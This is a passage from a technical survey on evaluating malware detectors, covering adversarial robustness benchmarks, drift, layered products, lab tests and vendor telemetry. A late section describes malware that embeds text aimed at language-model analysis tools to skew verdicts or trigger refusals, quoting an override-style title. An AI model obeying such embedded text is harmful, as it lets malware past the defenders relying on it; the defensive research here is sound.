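| B | 22% | 22% | 0.22 |

Detectors A and B have the same score, but against an attacker who changes at most 100,000 bytes, A catches all the malware and B misses 78% of it. Anyone comparing detectors for a particular threat therefore needs the curve as well as the area.

The formula also averages over variants. If one of a file's ten variants evades the detector, the file counts as nine-tenths detected, whereas a worst-case measure would count it as missed. A detector with a robustness score of 0.80 can therefore have a much lower worst-case detection rate.

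These are the results for eight of the 30 detectors. BBDnn and NGramConv are two more byte-reading networks, and the chunk and deletion versions use the certifiable methods described earlier.

| Detector | Held-out | Over time | Robustness | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees on EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| BBDnn, fixed-size chunks | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
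| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| MalConv, fixed-size chunks | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| BBDnn, byte deletion | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |

The held-out scores barely predict the differences in robustness. MalConv and the EMBER trees both score 0.99 on held-out files, but their robustness scores are 0.18 and 0.80. BBDnn and ResNet18 both have held-out scores of 0.97, but their robustness scores are near opposite ends of the range. ResNet18 failed even against the attacks that made the smallest changes.

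### Which EXE-Bench conclusions hold up

Ponte and colleagues conclude that hand-designed features still beat networks that read raw bytes. The trees' first place is fairly clear, since they lead or tie on every measure except speed. But they are only slightly more robust than BBDnn, which overtakes them once the attacker adds a few megabytes.

BBDnn's result may reflect the choice of attacks more than the network's robustness. BBDnn reads only about the first 100 kilobytes of a file, while MalConv reads about two million bytes. Ponte and colleagues point out that much of the added content may have fallen outside BBDnn's window, in which case a larger budget gave the attacker no advantage. A short window doesn't make a detector robust by itself, because NGramConv also reads less of the file than MalConv but scores lower. Still, 0.79 probably overstates BBDnn's robustness, and a better estimate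 would require attacks that target the part of the file it reads.

The certifiable detectors took too long to attack directly, so they were tested only on variants made against other detectors, and their scores are looser upper bounds on robustness. Even in this easier test, all six certifiable versions of BBDnn and all six of MalConv scored lower on robustness than the original networks, which strengthens the conclusion that these methods provide little protection against large additions. Most certifiable versions of NGramConv and of a fourth network, AvastStyleConv, scored higher than the originals, by up to 0.18, but a direct attack might erase those gains.

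None of this contradicts the certificates, because a proof that covers a few hundred bytes gives almost no protection over an area that extends to megabytes. Ponte and colleagues also had to shorten the input to the random-smoothing detectors to fit their hardware. They left certified accuracy out of the ranking because calculating it would have required about 4,000 altered copies of each file for some detectors.

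The scores over time are less reliable than the held-out scores, partly because they depend on dates inside the files, which can be forged. Ponte and colleagues discarded implausible dates, and only about 43,500 of the 125,921 files in the later collection ended up in the ten periods. If forged dates are more common in some kinds of malware, the remaining files underrepresent those kinds. The later files also come from a different source than EMBER, so the trees' fall from 0.99 to 0.78 combines the effects of time and the new source. The comparison between detectors is more reliable, because they all classified the same files.

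Speed has the largest influence on the overall ranking. The byte-deletion version of BBDnn takes about three seconds per file and ranks 22nd. Without the speed score, it would rank fourth, behind the same top three. Whether speed should count for a quarter of the total depends on the use. Three seconds per file may be acceptable for an analyst's queue but not for every download on a laptop. Ponte and colleagues provide a dashboard where readers can change the weights.

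EXE-Bench also has no detectors hardened by adversarial training (training on evasive variants with the correct label). The fastest published method took 5.7 days to go through fewer than 300,000 files three times, and EXE-Bench has twice as many training files. The attacked files all date from the same period as the training data, so the benchmark measures drift and evasion separately, while a detector in use has to handle both at once.

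### Attacks on a detector that adapts to drift

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked AdvDA, a Windows malware detector retrained every month. AdvDA converts each program into an image and learns features that look alike in old and new files. It was trained on files from an earlier period, with malware from March to May 2024, plus 500 labelled files from the current month. Li and colleagues tested it on the following month's malware and repeated this for five months, with thresholds set for false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Each month, 27% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before.

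The tests used two attackers. The feature attacker knows everything about the detector and may shift every pixel of the image by at most 2 or 8 steps on a scale of 255. The program attacker sees only the detector's scores. It modifies the actual program, may increase its size by at most 5%, and gets scores for about 240 variants per file.

Li and colleagues compared the undefended detector with eight hardened ones, six trained on altered pixel values and two on modified programs. The table shows the undefended detector and four of the hardened ones. The last column is a rough estimate, the detection rate before the attack multiplied by the share of attacks that failed.

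| Training | Success of feature attack (8 steps) | Success of program attack | Detection before attack | Estimated detection after program attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 61% |
| Pixel changes of up to 2 steps | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 57% |
| Pixel changes of up to 8 steps | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 52% |
| Modified programs, recent files only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 66% |
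| Modified programs, old and recent files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 30% |

The detector that the program attack evades least often is the worst choice in the table. Hardening it on both old and recent files reduced the attack's success rate from 12.9% to 3.2%, but detection of unmodified malware fell from 70.3% to 31.3%. It would therefore catch about half as much modified malware as the undefended detector. It also took 18.4 hours to prepare for each month, compared with 0.24 hours for the undefended detector and 0.76 hours for the one hardened on recent files alone.

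The estimates are probably too high. To compare the detectors on equal terms, Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine detectors caught before any modification. This left between 54 and 541 files per test, which were the easiest to recognise, so attacks on the rest would probably succeed more often. The monthly results also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points around the 12.9%, so the small differences between detectors in that column are not reliable.

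The 12.9% is surprisingly low for an undefended detector. Li and colleagues checked that the attack software worked by running it on MalConv, where it succeeded more than 90% of the time. They suggest that AdvDA's image network ignores small, local changes. But the ResNet18 detector in EXE-Bench uses the same type of network and was among the easiest to evade. The two detectors were trained differently and faced different attacks, so neither result settles whether image-based detectors are robust.

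### What hardening on one kind of variant shows about others

Hardening worked against the kind of variant used in training but did little against the other kind. The detectors hardened on modified programs failed against every feature attack, and those hardened on pixel changes did about as well against modified programs as the undefended detector. Even within one kind of attack, protection weakened when the changes were larger than those used in training. The detector hardened on changes of up to 2 steps let through 3.2% of attacks within that limit but 75.9% of larger ones.

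The feature attacker never produces a program, so its 100% success rate doesn't show that real malware could do the same. The failure against modified programs matters more in practice, because those programs are meant to be working malware. Training on small pixel changes could not rule out this failure, since modifying a program can replace a byte with any other value, far outside a limit of 8 steps.

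Many developers test their defences only against the kind of attack they trained them on. *Phantomware* (2026) makes this criticism of an earlier defence, EXE-scanner, whose developers used the same attacks to create the training and test variants. Such a test shows whether the detector learned to recognise the output of those attacks, but not how it would perform against an attacker who uses another method.

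Adding variants to the training data can still be worthwhile. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* found that training on correctly labelled variants consistently lowered evasion on two datasets. *REPLICANT* (2026) combines hardening with regular updates for Android detectors and reports that the combination keeps the benefits of both. To show that hardening protects against attacks in general, an evaluator would have to test the detector on types of attack left out of training. Certificates and monotone detectors are attractive because they avoid this problem within a class of changes by providing a proof for the whole class.

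### A detector built in stages

Commercial products combine several detectors, so an attack that defeats one of them may fail against the product. To study this, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built OBELISK, a three-stage detector described in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*. The first stage checks files against 236 malware signatures and a list of known harmless files. Files this stage can't classify go to decision trees that use EMBER features. The last stage is a neural network that analyses a record of the program's behaviour in an emulator, which imitates Windows.

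The researchers tested 37 configurations, each with a false positive rate of about 1%. In the standard configuration, every file that the trees do not flag goes on to the emulator. Analysis takes four seconds or more per file on average, because nearly all harmless programs go through all three stages. In the other 36, the trees can also classify a file as benign and stop the analysis if its score is low enough. Some of these configurations also train the later stages only on files that the earlier ones could not classify.

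The shortcuts barely reduced accuracy on unmodified files. The configuration that used them most aggressively detected about 96% of malware and was among the fastest. Under attack, configurations of this type were the least robust, and the slow standard one was the most robust in nearly every test. If the trees can clear a file by themselves, an attacker who gets past the signatures only has to fool the trees. In the most aggressive configuration, the behavioural network had trained on only 3,373 records, compared with 67,611 in the standard one, and it stopped virtually no attack that reached it. A held-out evaluation would have favoured the aggressive configuration because it measures speed and accuracy but not how easily an attacker can evade detection.

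Ponte and colleagues gave their attackers four levels of knowledge. The least informed attacker had only a substitute detector, while the others knew OBELISK's signatures, its decision trees, or both. They made variants of 700 malicious files, 100 from each of seven families, and counted a file as missed if any of its variants evaded the whole system. This measure is closer to worst-case detection than EXE-Bench's, which averages over variants.

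In the standard configuration, the signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker didn't know them and about 25% when the attacker did. They caught a much smaller share of ordinary malware than the 75% figure suggests. Together with the list of harmless files, they classified only about 13% of the ordinary test set, which would be less than a third of the malware even if all of those files were malicious. Many signatures therefore probably matched by-products of the modification instead of the original malicious code. An attacker who knows the signatures can avoid those by-products, which removes most of the protection.

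The 25% may be optimistic. The researchers collected the signatures in April 2025, while the malware dates from 2022 or earlier, so the people who wrote the signatures may already have seen some of the test files. In practice, signatures have to recognise malware that appears after they are written.

All these results come from transfer tests, in which Ponte and colleagues made variants against a substitute detector or OBELISK's early stages and then tried them on the full system. They did not develop attacks by querying the full system. At four seconds per file, 500 queries on each of 700 files would take about 16 days for a single attack on the standard configuration. They acknowledge that an attacker who could query the full system would do at least as well, so their detection rates are upper bounds. They also did not try to disguise a program's behaviour, so the last stage remains largely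 untested.

### Why the attacker must know about the defence

The signature results illustrate a general problem in testing defences. A defence changes which files evade the detector, so variants made against the undefended version may fail only because they were not designed for the new one. An attacker who knows about the defence would search for the files that still get through. Testing OBELISK only against the uninformed attacker would overstate the signatures' protection against an informed one by a factor of three.

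Collections of ready-made variants have the same weakness. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* acknowledges that many of its samples evade only the less robust classifiers. Such a collection is useful for training and for finding detectors that fail easily, but catching everything in it is little evidence that a detector will withstand a new attack.

A defence can also increase the computation an attacker needs without making evasion impossible, and testers with limited computing power may wrongly conclude that evasion is impossible. Herzog and colleagues guarded against this when they tested their own detector, MalSets. Applying the full-knowledge attack directly would have needed about a trillion operations for each step of the search. They worked out an exact shortcut for their design that reduced this to about a million, so the attack did not fail for lack of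 computing power.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) applies a similar standard to a neural network that Gmail partly relies on to detect malware. Changes of a few bytes, developed on other models, fooled the network. The researchers then tested their defence against an attacker who could spend heavily on training more models with exactly the same pipeline, and reported a 75% improvement in robustness. Because this attacker could copy the system's development process, the test is better evidence of robustness than one using the old variants would have been.

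Testing with an informed attacker measures how much protection remains if attackers find out how the defence works. Real attackers may not always know this, but signatures and static models often sit on users' own machines, where an attacker can examine them.

### When attacked files enter the training data

In most adaptive tests, the detector stays the same while the attacker searches for files that evade it. In practice, analysts eventually label some of these files, and the detector learns from them. In MalSets, published in November 2026, Herzog and colleagues measured the effect of an attack with and without this feedback.

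They used 224,965 Google Play apps, about a tenth of them malicious. MalSets and 12 existing detectors trained on apps from 2021, and each month they received labels for 400 new apps, usually the ones about which they were least certain. The results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024 in three settings:

1. Nobody attacks the detector.
2. The attacker modifies malware every month, but the modified apps never enter the training data.
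3. The attacker modifies every malicious app from January 2022 onward, and the modified apps replace the originals in the pool from which the analysts choose.

The third setting has two versions. In one, the attacker stops as soon as the detector labels an app benign. In the other, the attacker continues until the detector assigns that label with high confidence, so that the app is unlikely to reach an analyst. The table below gives F1 scores, in per cent, under the full-knowledge attack, and includes a version of MalSets without the monotone constraint.

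| Detector | No attack | Attack, no feedback | Feedback, attacker stops early | Feedback, attacker avoids analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 0.0 | 17.4 | 17.7 |
| DRMD | 43.6 | 0.0 | 32.3 | 34.1 |
| MalSets without the constraint | 48.1 | 2.3 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |

Without feedback, the attack reduced the scores of three of these detectors to zero. With feedback, DRMD, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, recovered about three-quarters of its original score, while Drebin did not recover. A test without feedback can therefore greatly underestimate how well a regularly updated detector would perform over time, and the error varies by detector. Such a test is still the right way to measure what an attacker can do before the next update.

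The results also make the choice between the two versions of MalSets less obvious. Without feedback, the monotone constraint adds 36 points under attack. If analysts label some of the modified apps and the attacker stops early, it adds less than two points, about as much as results vary between training runs. The gain rises to about eight points if the attacker tries to stay out of the analysts' sample. When nobody attacks, the unconstrained version is about ten points better.

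The recovery depends on favourable assumptions. The analysts always label apps correctly, even those modified to look harmless. The attacker also uses the same method for three years, so each update hardens the detector against the kind of variant it will face next. Li and colleagues' results suggest that a change of method could undo much of the gain. MalSets' score stayed constant, but all five attackers made only additions, the one kind of change its proof covers.

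## Evidence from security products and machines in use

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the files and ran the detectors themselves. Evidence from ordinary use is scarcer, because few people outside security companies can see what happens on many customers' machines. The main sources are a study of programs that users opened, laboratory tests of commercial products, and vendors' reports.

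### Behavioural detectors on users' machines

Kaya and colleagues obtained about a million traces that an antivirus vendor had recorded on Windows machines in more than 100 countries between January and July 2018. The traces cover about 900 malicious and 25,000 benign programs, many of which ran on several machines. Users had opened these programs after the vendor's earlier checks failed to settle whether they were malicious. A behavioural detector on an endpoint has to classify programs of this kind.

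For comparison, the researchers collected traces from two commercial sandboxes, covering about 110,000 malicious and 40,000 benign programs from EMBER, SOREL-20M and other public collections. They trained three types of neural network on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones. One type detects short runs of consecutive actions, and the other two process the trace as a sequence. The table gives their detection rates, in per cent, at a 1% false positive rate.

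| Training traces | Test traces | Short runs | Sequence, hybrid | Sequence, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox 1 | Sandbox 1 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 93.2 |
| Sandbox 1 | Sandbox 2 | 70.4 | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| Sandbox 1 | Endpoints | 16.7 | 10.2 | 8.3 |
| Sandbox 2 | Endpoints | 17.3 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Endpoints | Endpoints | 49.5 | 43.5 | 42.8 |

The best detector caught 95% of the malware in the sandbox where it was trained, but only 17% on users' machines. The test set from users' machines has about 400 malicious and 8,100 benign programs, so a detector with that detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would raise roughly 70 correct alarms and 81 false ones. Training on traces from users' machines nearly tripled the detection rate, even though the traces came from only about 500 malicious programs.

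Even these figures are somewhat optimistic. Kaya and colleagues had too little endpoint malware for a separate validation set, so they used the test set to choose each detector's settings and averaged the best 20 versions. When they chose the settings by performance in the first sandbox, as a developer without endpoint data might, the 16.7% fell to 11.2%. The detectors also used each complete trace, but ransomware may already have encrypted the user's files by the time a trace ends, and a detector that had to classify a program earlier would have less information.

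The results could also be worse than a vendor would get today, because the data is from 2018, comes from a single vendor's customers and contains no network activity. A vendor could also train on far more endpoint malware. In a separate experiment, the detection rate rose from 35% with a quarter of the training data to 41% with half and 46% with all of it. The test set had only about 400 malicious programs, so the 95% margin of error on the 49.5% is about plus or minus five points.

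Kaya and colleagues doubt that more data would close the gap. Even if each doubling of the data kept adding five percentage points, reaching 95% would take about ten more doublings. That is a thousand times as much data, or about half a million malicious programs that had got past a product's earlier stages. The gains might well shrink long before then.

### Why the detection rate falls

Much of the fall comes from the choice of programs, since public collections contain plenty of malware that a product's earlier stages would already have stopped. Kaya and colleagues tested this by changing the mix of malware families in the sandbox test set to match the endpoint one. With the same detector and sandbox, the detection rate fell from 93% to 63%. Malware from no known family was especially hard to detect, and made up 24% of the endpoint malware but only 5% of the sandbox malware.

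Benign programs on endpoints are also hard to classify. Nearly 8% of those in the endpoint test set were updates to Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus product, which change sensitive parts of the system much as malware does. The sandbox test set contained only two such updates. When Windows Defender updates were the only benign programs in the test, the endpoint-trained detector's ROC AUC fell from 87.5% to 62.6%.

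Many benchmarks leave out programs on which antivirus engines disagree. Kaya and colleagues counted a program as borderline if between one and 19 engines flagged it, and 28% of the endpoint test set was borderline. Leaving these programs out raised the endpoint-trained detector's score from 49.5% to 66.9%. A detector in use has to classify them too, so the higher figure would overstate how well it protects its users.

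The rest of the fall has to do with programs behaving differently in different environments. The researchers scored how much pairs of traces differed, with lower scores for more similar traces. Traces of software from Opera, the browser maker, differed by an average of 0.05 within the first sandbox and 0.69 between endpoints. In a sandbox, a program usually runs with the same settings each time and nobody clicks on anything. One benign game launcher downloaded files in one sandbox and stopped almost immediately in the other, and the game never started in either.

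Detectors can also learn quirks of the sandbox. One feature appeared in 9% of the programs in the first sandbox's training data, all of them malware. On endpoints it appeared in 0.2% of programs, none of them malicious. Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 such features, which apparently reflect the software installed on each sandbox. Some malware also stops early when it recognises a sandbox, so the detectors learned to treat very short traces as suspicious. This helped detection in the sandbox but hurt it on endpoints, where short traces are no more likely than longer ones to come from malware.

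These differences affect a sandbox-trained detector as soon as it is deployed, whereas concept drift builds up over time. They also affect goodware as much, or nearly as much, as malware. The researchers added a method that declines to classify unfamiliar traces and set it to reject 10% of the sandbox test traces. It then rejected 53% of the malicious and 39% of the benign endpoint traces.

To improve the sandbox-trained detector, Kaya and colleagues matched the mix of malware families in its training data to that on endpoints and trained the network to respond similarly to two traces of the same program. Detection rose from 17% to 22%. For the endpoint-trained detector, they replaced all-or-nothing labels on borderline programs with graded ones and applied the same consistency training, which raised detection from 49% to 52%. That gain is smaller than the margin of error on either figure.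 Training on endpoint traces instead of sandbox traces helped far more than any of these refinements.

The experiment cannot fully separate the remaining causes. The difference between 63% on the re-mixed sandbox test set and 49.5% on endpoints may come partly from the extra difficulty of endpoint behaviour and partly from the amount of training data. The first detector trained on about 46,000 malicious programs and the second on about 500.

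### How independent laboratories test products

Commercial products do far better than this in published tests. In March 2026, the Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives tested 20 home products against 10,000 malware samples. Its *Malware Protection Test* (2026) reports that the products protected the machine from 99.79% of the samples on average, with a worst result of 99.09%.

AV-Comparatives used telemetry, the data that products send back from users' machines, to choose recent and widespread malware. It grouped similar variants so that one program would not dominate the set. It began with slightly more than 10,000 samples and removed some that every product detected, starting with the oldest. Each product then went through the following steps on an up-to-date Windows 11 machine:

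1. The product scans the samples without an internet connection.
2. It scans them again with a connection, so that it can consult the vendor's cloud service.
3. The tester runs every sample that none of these scans detected.
4. The sample counts as a miss if the product fails to prevent or reverse all of its changes within a set time.

On average, the products detected 91.2% of the samples offline and 96.8% online. After the remaining samples had run, the products had protected the machine from 99.79% of all the samples. Protection is broader than detection because a product may fail to recognise a file but still block what it does.

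False alarms affect a product's award. *Details of False Alarms*, AV-Comparatives' appendix to the test (2026), explains that the laboratory tolerates ten false alarms before it lowers a rating. F-Secure and TotalAV tied for the highest protection rate, 99.98%, but had 19 false alarms each and received the second-highest award. Microsoft had a rate of 99.93% with three false alarms and received the highest award. Panda had 54 false alarms and one of the lowest protection rates, so more false alarms do not necessarily mean better protection.

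These counts cannbe compared with detection rates at 1% or 0.1% false positives. Neither document gives the number of clean files needed to calculate a false positive rate, and AV-Comparatives counts several alarms on the same application as one and leaves out illegal copying tools. The appendix also reports that vendors sometimes defend a false alarm by saying that other engines flag the same file on a multi-scanner service. AV-Comparatives sees this copying increasingly often, and it is also relevant to benchmark labels.

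Other tests use different threats and scoring:

| Test | Threats | How false alarms count |
|---|---|---|
| AV-Comparatives, real-world protection | Malware from live web addresses | Many false alarms lower the award |
| AV-TEST | Current threats over two months | Lower a separate usability score |
| SE Labs | Public threats and targeted attacks | Lower the overall rating |
| MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations | Re-enactments of known groups' attacks | Included since 2024, with no overall ranking |

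AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) covered 20 home products, seven of which received the highest award. A business test from March to June used 400 cases. The best three products each scored 99.8%, according to J-Stories' *Independent testing shows which business security products actually hold up*, which corresponds to one miss each. If the cases were a random sample of threats, a product with one miss could have a true failure rate of up to about 1.4%, so a difference of two or three misses is weak evidence that one product protects better than another.

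AV-TEST (2026), a German laboratory, evaluated 16 home products in May and June with default settings, all protection layers active, and access to updates and cloud services. SE Labs, a British laboratory, tested every product against the same mixture of public threats and targeted attacks built from well-established techniques, according to its statement in AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026). MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, re-enacts the known methods of particular attackers and publishes what each product detected at each step.

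AMTSO, the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, is an industry body whose members include vendors and testers. Its standard requires testers to publish a plan, notify vendors, and let them comment and dispute results. Compliance makes a test more open and fairer to vendors, but it does not show that the samples represent what users encounter or that the attacks are difficult.

Vendors fund much of product testing. AV-Comparatives publishes its reports for free and earns fees from vendors, and MITRE charges them to take part in its evaluations. A laboratory that depends on these fees has some reason to keep vendors willing to participate. Disclosing test methods reduces this problem but does not remove it, especially where vendors can choose which tests to enter.

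### What a protection rate leaves out

None of these tests is adaptive. The 10,000 samples in the AV-Comparatives test, for example, were the same for every product.

More demanding tests use a human attacker. In AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025 Consumer* (2025), testers carried out 15 attacks by hand and counted a machine as compromised if they gained stable remote control of it. Each attack therefore accounts for almost seven percentage points of a product's score. Vendors could opt out before the test began, and AV-Comparatives notes that some were still improving their products, so the products tested may be better than average.

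Some products fail the harder tests. *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 products passed AV-Comparatives' 2026 test of endpoint prevention and response. AV-Comparatives separately studied malware from advanced persistent threat groups, which are often linked to governments. It found that products relying heavily on static indicators may miss altered versions of known malware, AAP reported. This agrees with the laboratory evidence on variants, but it doesn't give a rate to compare with results from an adaptive test.

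AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February 2026 and tested the products with their latest updates at the beginning of March, so vendors had about a month to learn about even the newest samples. In Kaya and colleagues' data, on average 67% of a malicious program's traces came from the first 24 hours after it first appeared on a user's machine. The vendor may have blocked some of these programs later, which would make the first day look more important than it was. Even so, a test a month later can miss the period in which many infections occur.

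In *We Need to Talk About AntiViruses*, Botacin, Ceschin and colleagues (2020) make the related criticism that few organisations evaluate antivirus products and most evaluations compare only detection rates. Such comparisons neglect response time, which is how long a product takes to start detecting a new threat, and detection regression, in which a product stops detecting a file it used to recognise. Measuring either requires repeated scans over time.

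Mittelstand Cafe's *13 Security-Pakete unter Windows 11 im Langzeittest für 6 Monate* (2026) describes a six-month test of 13 security packages for Windows 11. Six months of results give a steadier average than one month, but a tester would have to scan the same malware repeatedly to find out how quickly products start detecting it and whether they continue to.

Products also share technology. Ten of the 20 products in the March test use the Bitdefender, Avira or Avast engines. Their successes are therefore not independent, and one evasive file might get past several of them.

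### How several layers change the result

Security products don't depend on one classifier, which is the strongest objection to drawing conclusions from detector research. A file that evades the static model may still match a signature, have a poor reputation in the vendor's cloud or do something suspicious when it runs. In the March test, scans with an internet connection missed an average of 3.2% of the samples, but only 0.21% of all samples went on to compromise the machine. Protection at or after execution therefore stopped about 93% of the samples that the scans had missed.

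That is much higher than the 49.5% in Kaya and colleagues' experiment, but the two figures measure different things. The research detectors could use only a program's actions, but the products could also use cloud services, and their vendors had already had time to study the malware. The research detectors also ran at a fixed false positive rate, while vendors chose the thresholds for their own products.

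The effect of layers is simple to calculate. If the early stages stop a share *s* of all malware and the behavioural stage stops a share *b* of what remains, then:

overall detection = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

In Kaya and colleagues' hypothetical example, early stages stop 95% of malware and a behavioural stage stops 80% of the rest, so together they stop 99%. The table uses the same 95% with other values for the behavioural stage.

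| Behavioural detection of what remains | Overall detection | Misses per 10,000 malicious files |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.75% | 25 |
| 80% | 99.0% | 100 |
| 49.5% | 97.5% | about 250 |
| 17% | 95.9% | 415 |

If the behavioural detector misses half of the malware that reaches it, the product still has a detection rate above 97%, but there are ten times as many infections as in the first row. A vendor who measured a 95% detection rate for the behavioural stage on ordinary malware in a sandbox, and used that figure in the formula, would expect 25 misses and get about 250. The formula works only if *b* is measured on the files that the earlier stages let through.

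An attacker can lower both *s* and *b*, so layers also need testing together, as Ponte and colleagues did with OBELISK. False alarms also add up across layers when each stage can block a file independently, because a benign program has to get past all of them.

AV-Comparatives also points out that keeping part of the protection on the vendor's servers makes it harder for malware authors to adapt quickly to new rules. The vendor can see the attempts, and the cloud service may change between them. Attackers therefore have an easier task in an adaptive test that gives them unlimited access to a frozen detector.

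### What attackers do in practice

Many academic attacks use gradients, which show how each small change to an input would alter a model's score. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that attackers in practice prefer low-effort methods based on trial and error and knowledge of the field. It also argues that a real target is a whole system, of which the model is only one part. If so, a test against an attacker with a perfect copy of the model may measure a threat that few organisations face.

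This is a good reason to include simple attacks in an evaluation and to report how much effort they take. It is a weaker reason to disregard evasion, since simple attacks can succeed, as Herzog and colleagues' labels-only attacker often did. The evidence about real attackers is also incomplete, because investigators learn mostly from attacks that somebody noticed, and the attacks that evade detection best are the least likely to be noticed.

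Incident reports also show only which methods attackers have needed so far. Attackers have no reason to use elaborate methods when simple ones work, so the lack of elaborate attacks in these reports is weak evidence of how secure a product would be if its simple weaknesses were fixed.

### Twelve of 405 AI-linked samples

Vendors' telemetry comes closest to a direct count of attacks in use. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for 405 AI-linked malware samples in the company's telemetry. Only 12, or 3%, had appeared on customers' endpoints. Most of the others were demonstrations, tests of security products, or ordinary malware that used an AI company's name as a lure.

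The finding shows that not every sample in a public repository represents an attack. Many of the demonstrations pointed at the author's own machine or contained test settings. Some samples came from companies checking whether their defences recognised malware reported in the news. Benchmarks built from public repositories may contain such files, and a detector's score on these files is weak evidence of how well it protects machines in use.

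Unit 42's products raised alerts on all 12 samples and, by its account, blocked every attempt to deliver them to customers. The most widespread was a fake recipe application that reached more than 50 organisations. Its valid-looking digital signature at first kept static detection from flagging it. Behavioural signals and then a cloud verdict identified it, so other layers of detection made up for the one that missed it.

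The count is nevertheless much narrower than "3% of AI malware reaches its targets" would suggest, for several reasons:

- Unit 42 started from samples already known to its own sandbox, VirusTotal or published research. Malware that nobody had linked to AI was never on the list.
- It searched for exact digital fingerprints, and changing one byte gives a file a new fingerprint. One ransomware family accounted for seven of the 12 samples, all compiled within six days.
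- The endpoint records cover only Palo Alto Networks customers and only December 2024 to June 2025, so they end more than a year before the report appeared.
- The 3% is a share of distinct files. It doesn't measure how often attacks happen, and the recipe application alone reached dozens of organisations.

The perfect detection record also comes from only 12 samples. Even if these were independent draws from all AI-linked malware, zero misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 22%. They were not independent, since seven came from one family. More importantly, telemetry records only what a product observes. A malicious program that the product classified as harmless, or that ran on a machine without the product, leaves no entry marked as a miss. Data from more customers would not solve this problem. An investigator would need another source, such as a forensic examination of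 machines chosen regardless of whether the product had raised an alarm.

Some attacks may not involve an AI-linked file at all. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), also from Unit 42, describes campaigns in which AI agents carried out intrusions with standard tools. A search for AI-linked malware samples could miss such a campaign completely. This helps to reconcile the August endpoint count with the same team's warning two days later that AI had moved the advantage from defenders to attackers (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). The count covers known files up to mid-2025, while the warning concerns what attackers were doing with newer AI models.

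### Malware with text aimed at AI analysis tools

Some analysis tools now pass text from a suspicious file to a language model to help classify the file. The model receives the analyst's request and the file's contents together, so it may treat text in the file as an instruction. Malware authors have begun to exploit this by adding text that does nothing when the program runs and is meant only for the model.

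*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), written for the security group Cisco Talos, traces the practice through 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The most effective techniques shifted the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. This rate covers only those techniques against the tools tested, so it is not an estimate of how often such malware gets past a product. The text also has to be readable to work, which gives defenders something to search for.

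*GuardBreaker*, an article on WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the security company ESET, describes a script used to attack a target in Ukraine by a group that ESET calls Russia-aligned. The script contained text meant to make a language model refuse to continue its analysis before it reached the malicious code. This shows that the group expected an AI tool among the defences, but not that the target used one or that the trick worked.

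Both reports support part of Apruzzese and colleagues' argument, because the attackers adapted to machine learning without calculating anything. Reusing the text was just as easy, and Fetterman found it word for word in nine further scripts from at least four actors. But the reports also show that attackers respond to the kind of detector they expect to meet. Fixed test sets collected before such detectors became common cannot capture that response.

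The usual way of scoring detectors also doesn't account for language models that give no verdict. A classifier with a threshold always produces a verdict, but a language model may refuse, reach its length limit or stop partway through a file. Suppose a tool examines 100 malicious files, flags 70, labels 10 benign and gives no verdict on the other 20. Leaving out those 20 gives a detection rate of 87.5%, and counting them as alarms gives 90%, but the tool flagged only 70% of the files. Testers should report all three outcomes, because an attack can succeed by making the tool refuse, even if the tool labels no file benign.

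A refusal or unfinished analysis should never count as a clean verdict, in the test or the product. Its effect on the user depends on what the product does next. If the product lets the file run, the 20 cases are misses in practice. If it blocks every such file, the tester also has to count refusals on benign files, because those become false alarms. If it sends the file to another stage, the tester has to test the whole product to learn the result.

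AV-Comparatives, which tests security products, puts a case in a separate "user-dependent" category when the product asks the user what to do and the wrong answer would let the malware change the system. It gives these cases half credit in the protection rate and publishes how many there were, so readers who disagree with the half credit can recalculate the rate.

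## What a robustness report must state

Papers on malware detectors often omit the counts and scoring rules readers need to recalculate a result, so it can be hard to tell whether two robustness figures measure the same thing.

### Surveys of published practice

Arp and colleagues looked for ten common mistakes in 30 papers that apply machine learning to security. The papers appeared over ten years at the four leading security conferences, and six were about malware detection. Two reviewers read each paper independently, then settled their differences with a third present. Their initial ratings agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

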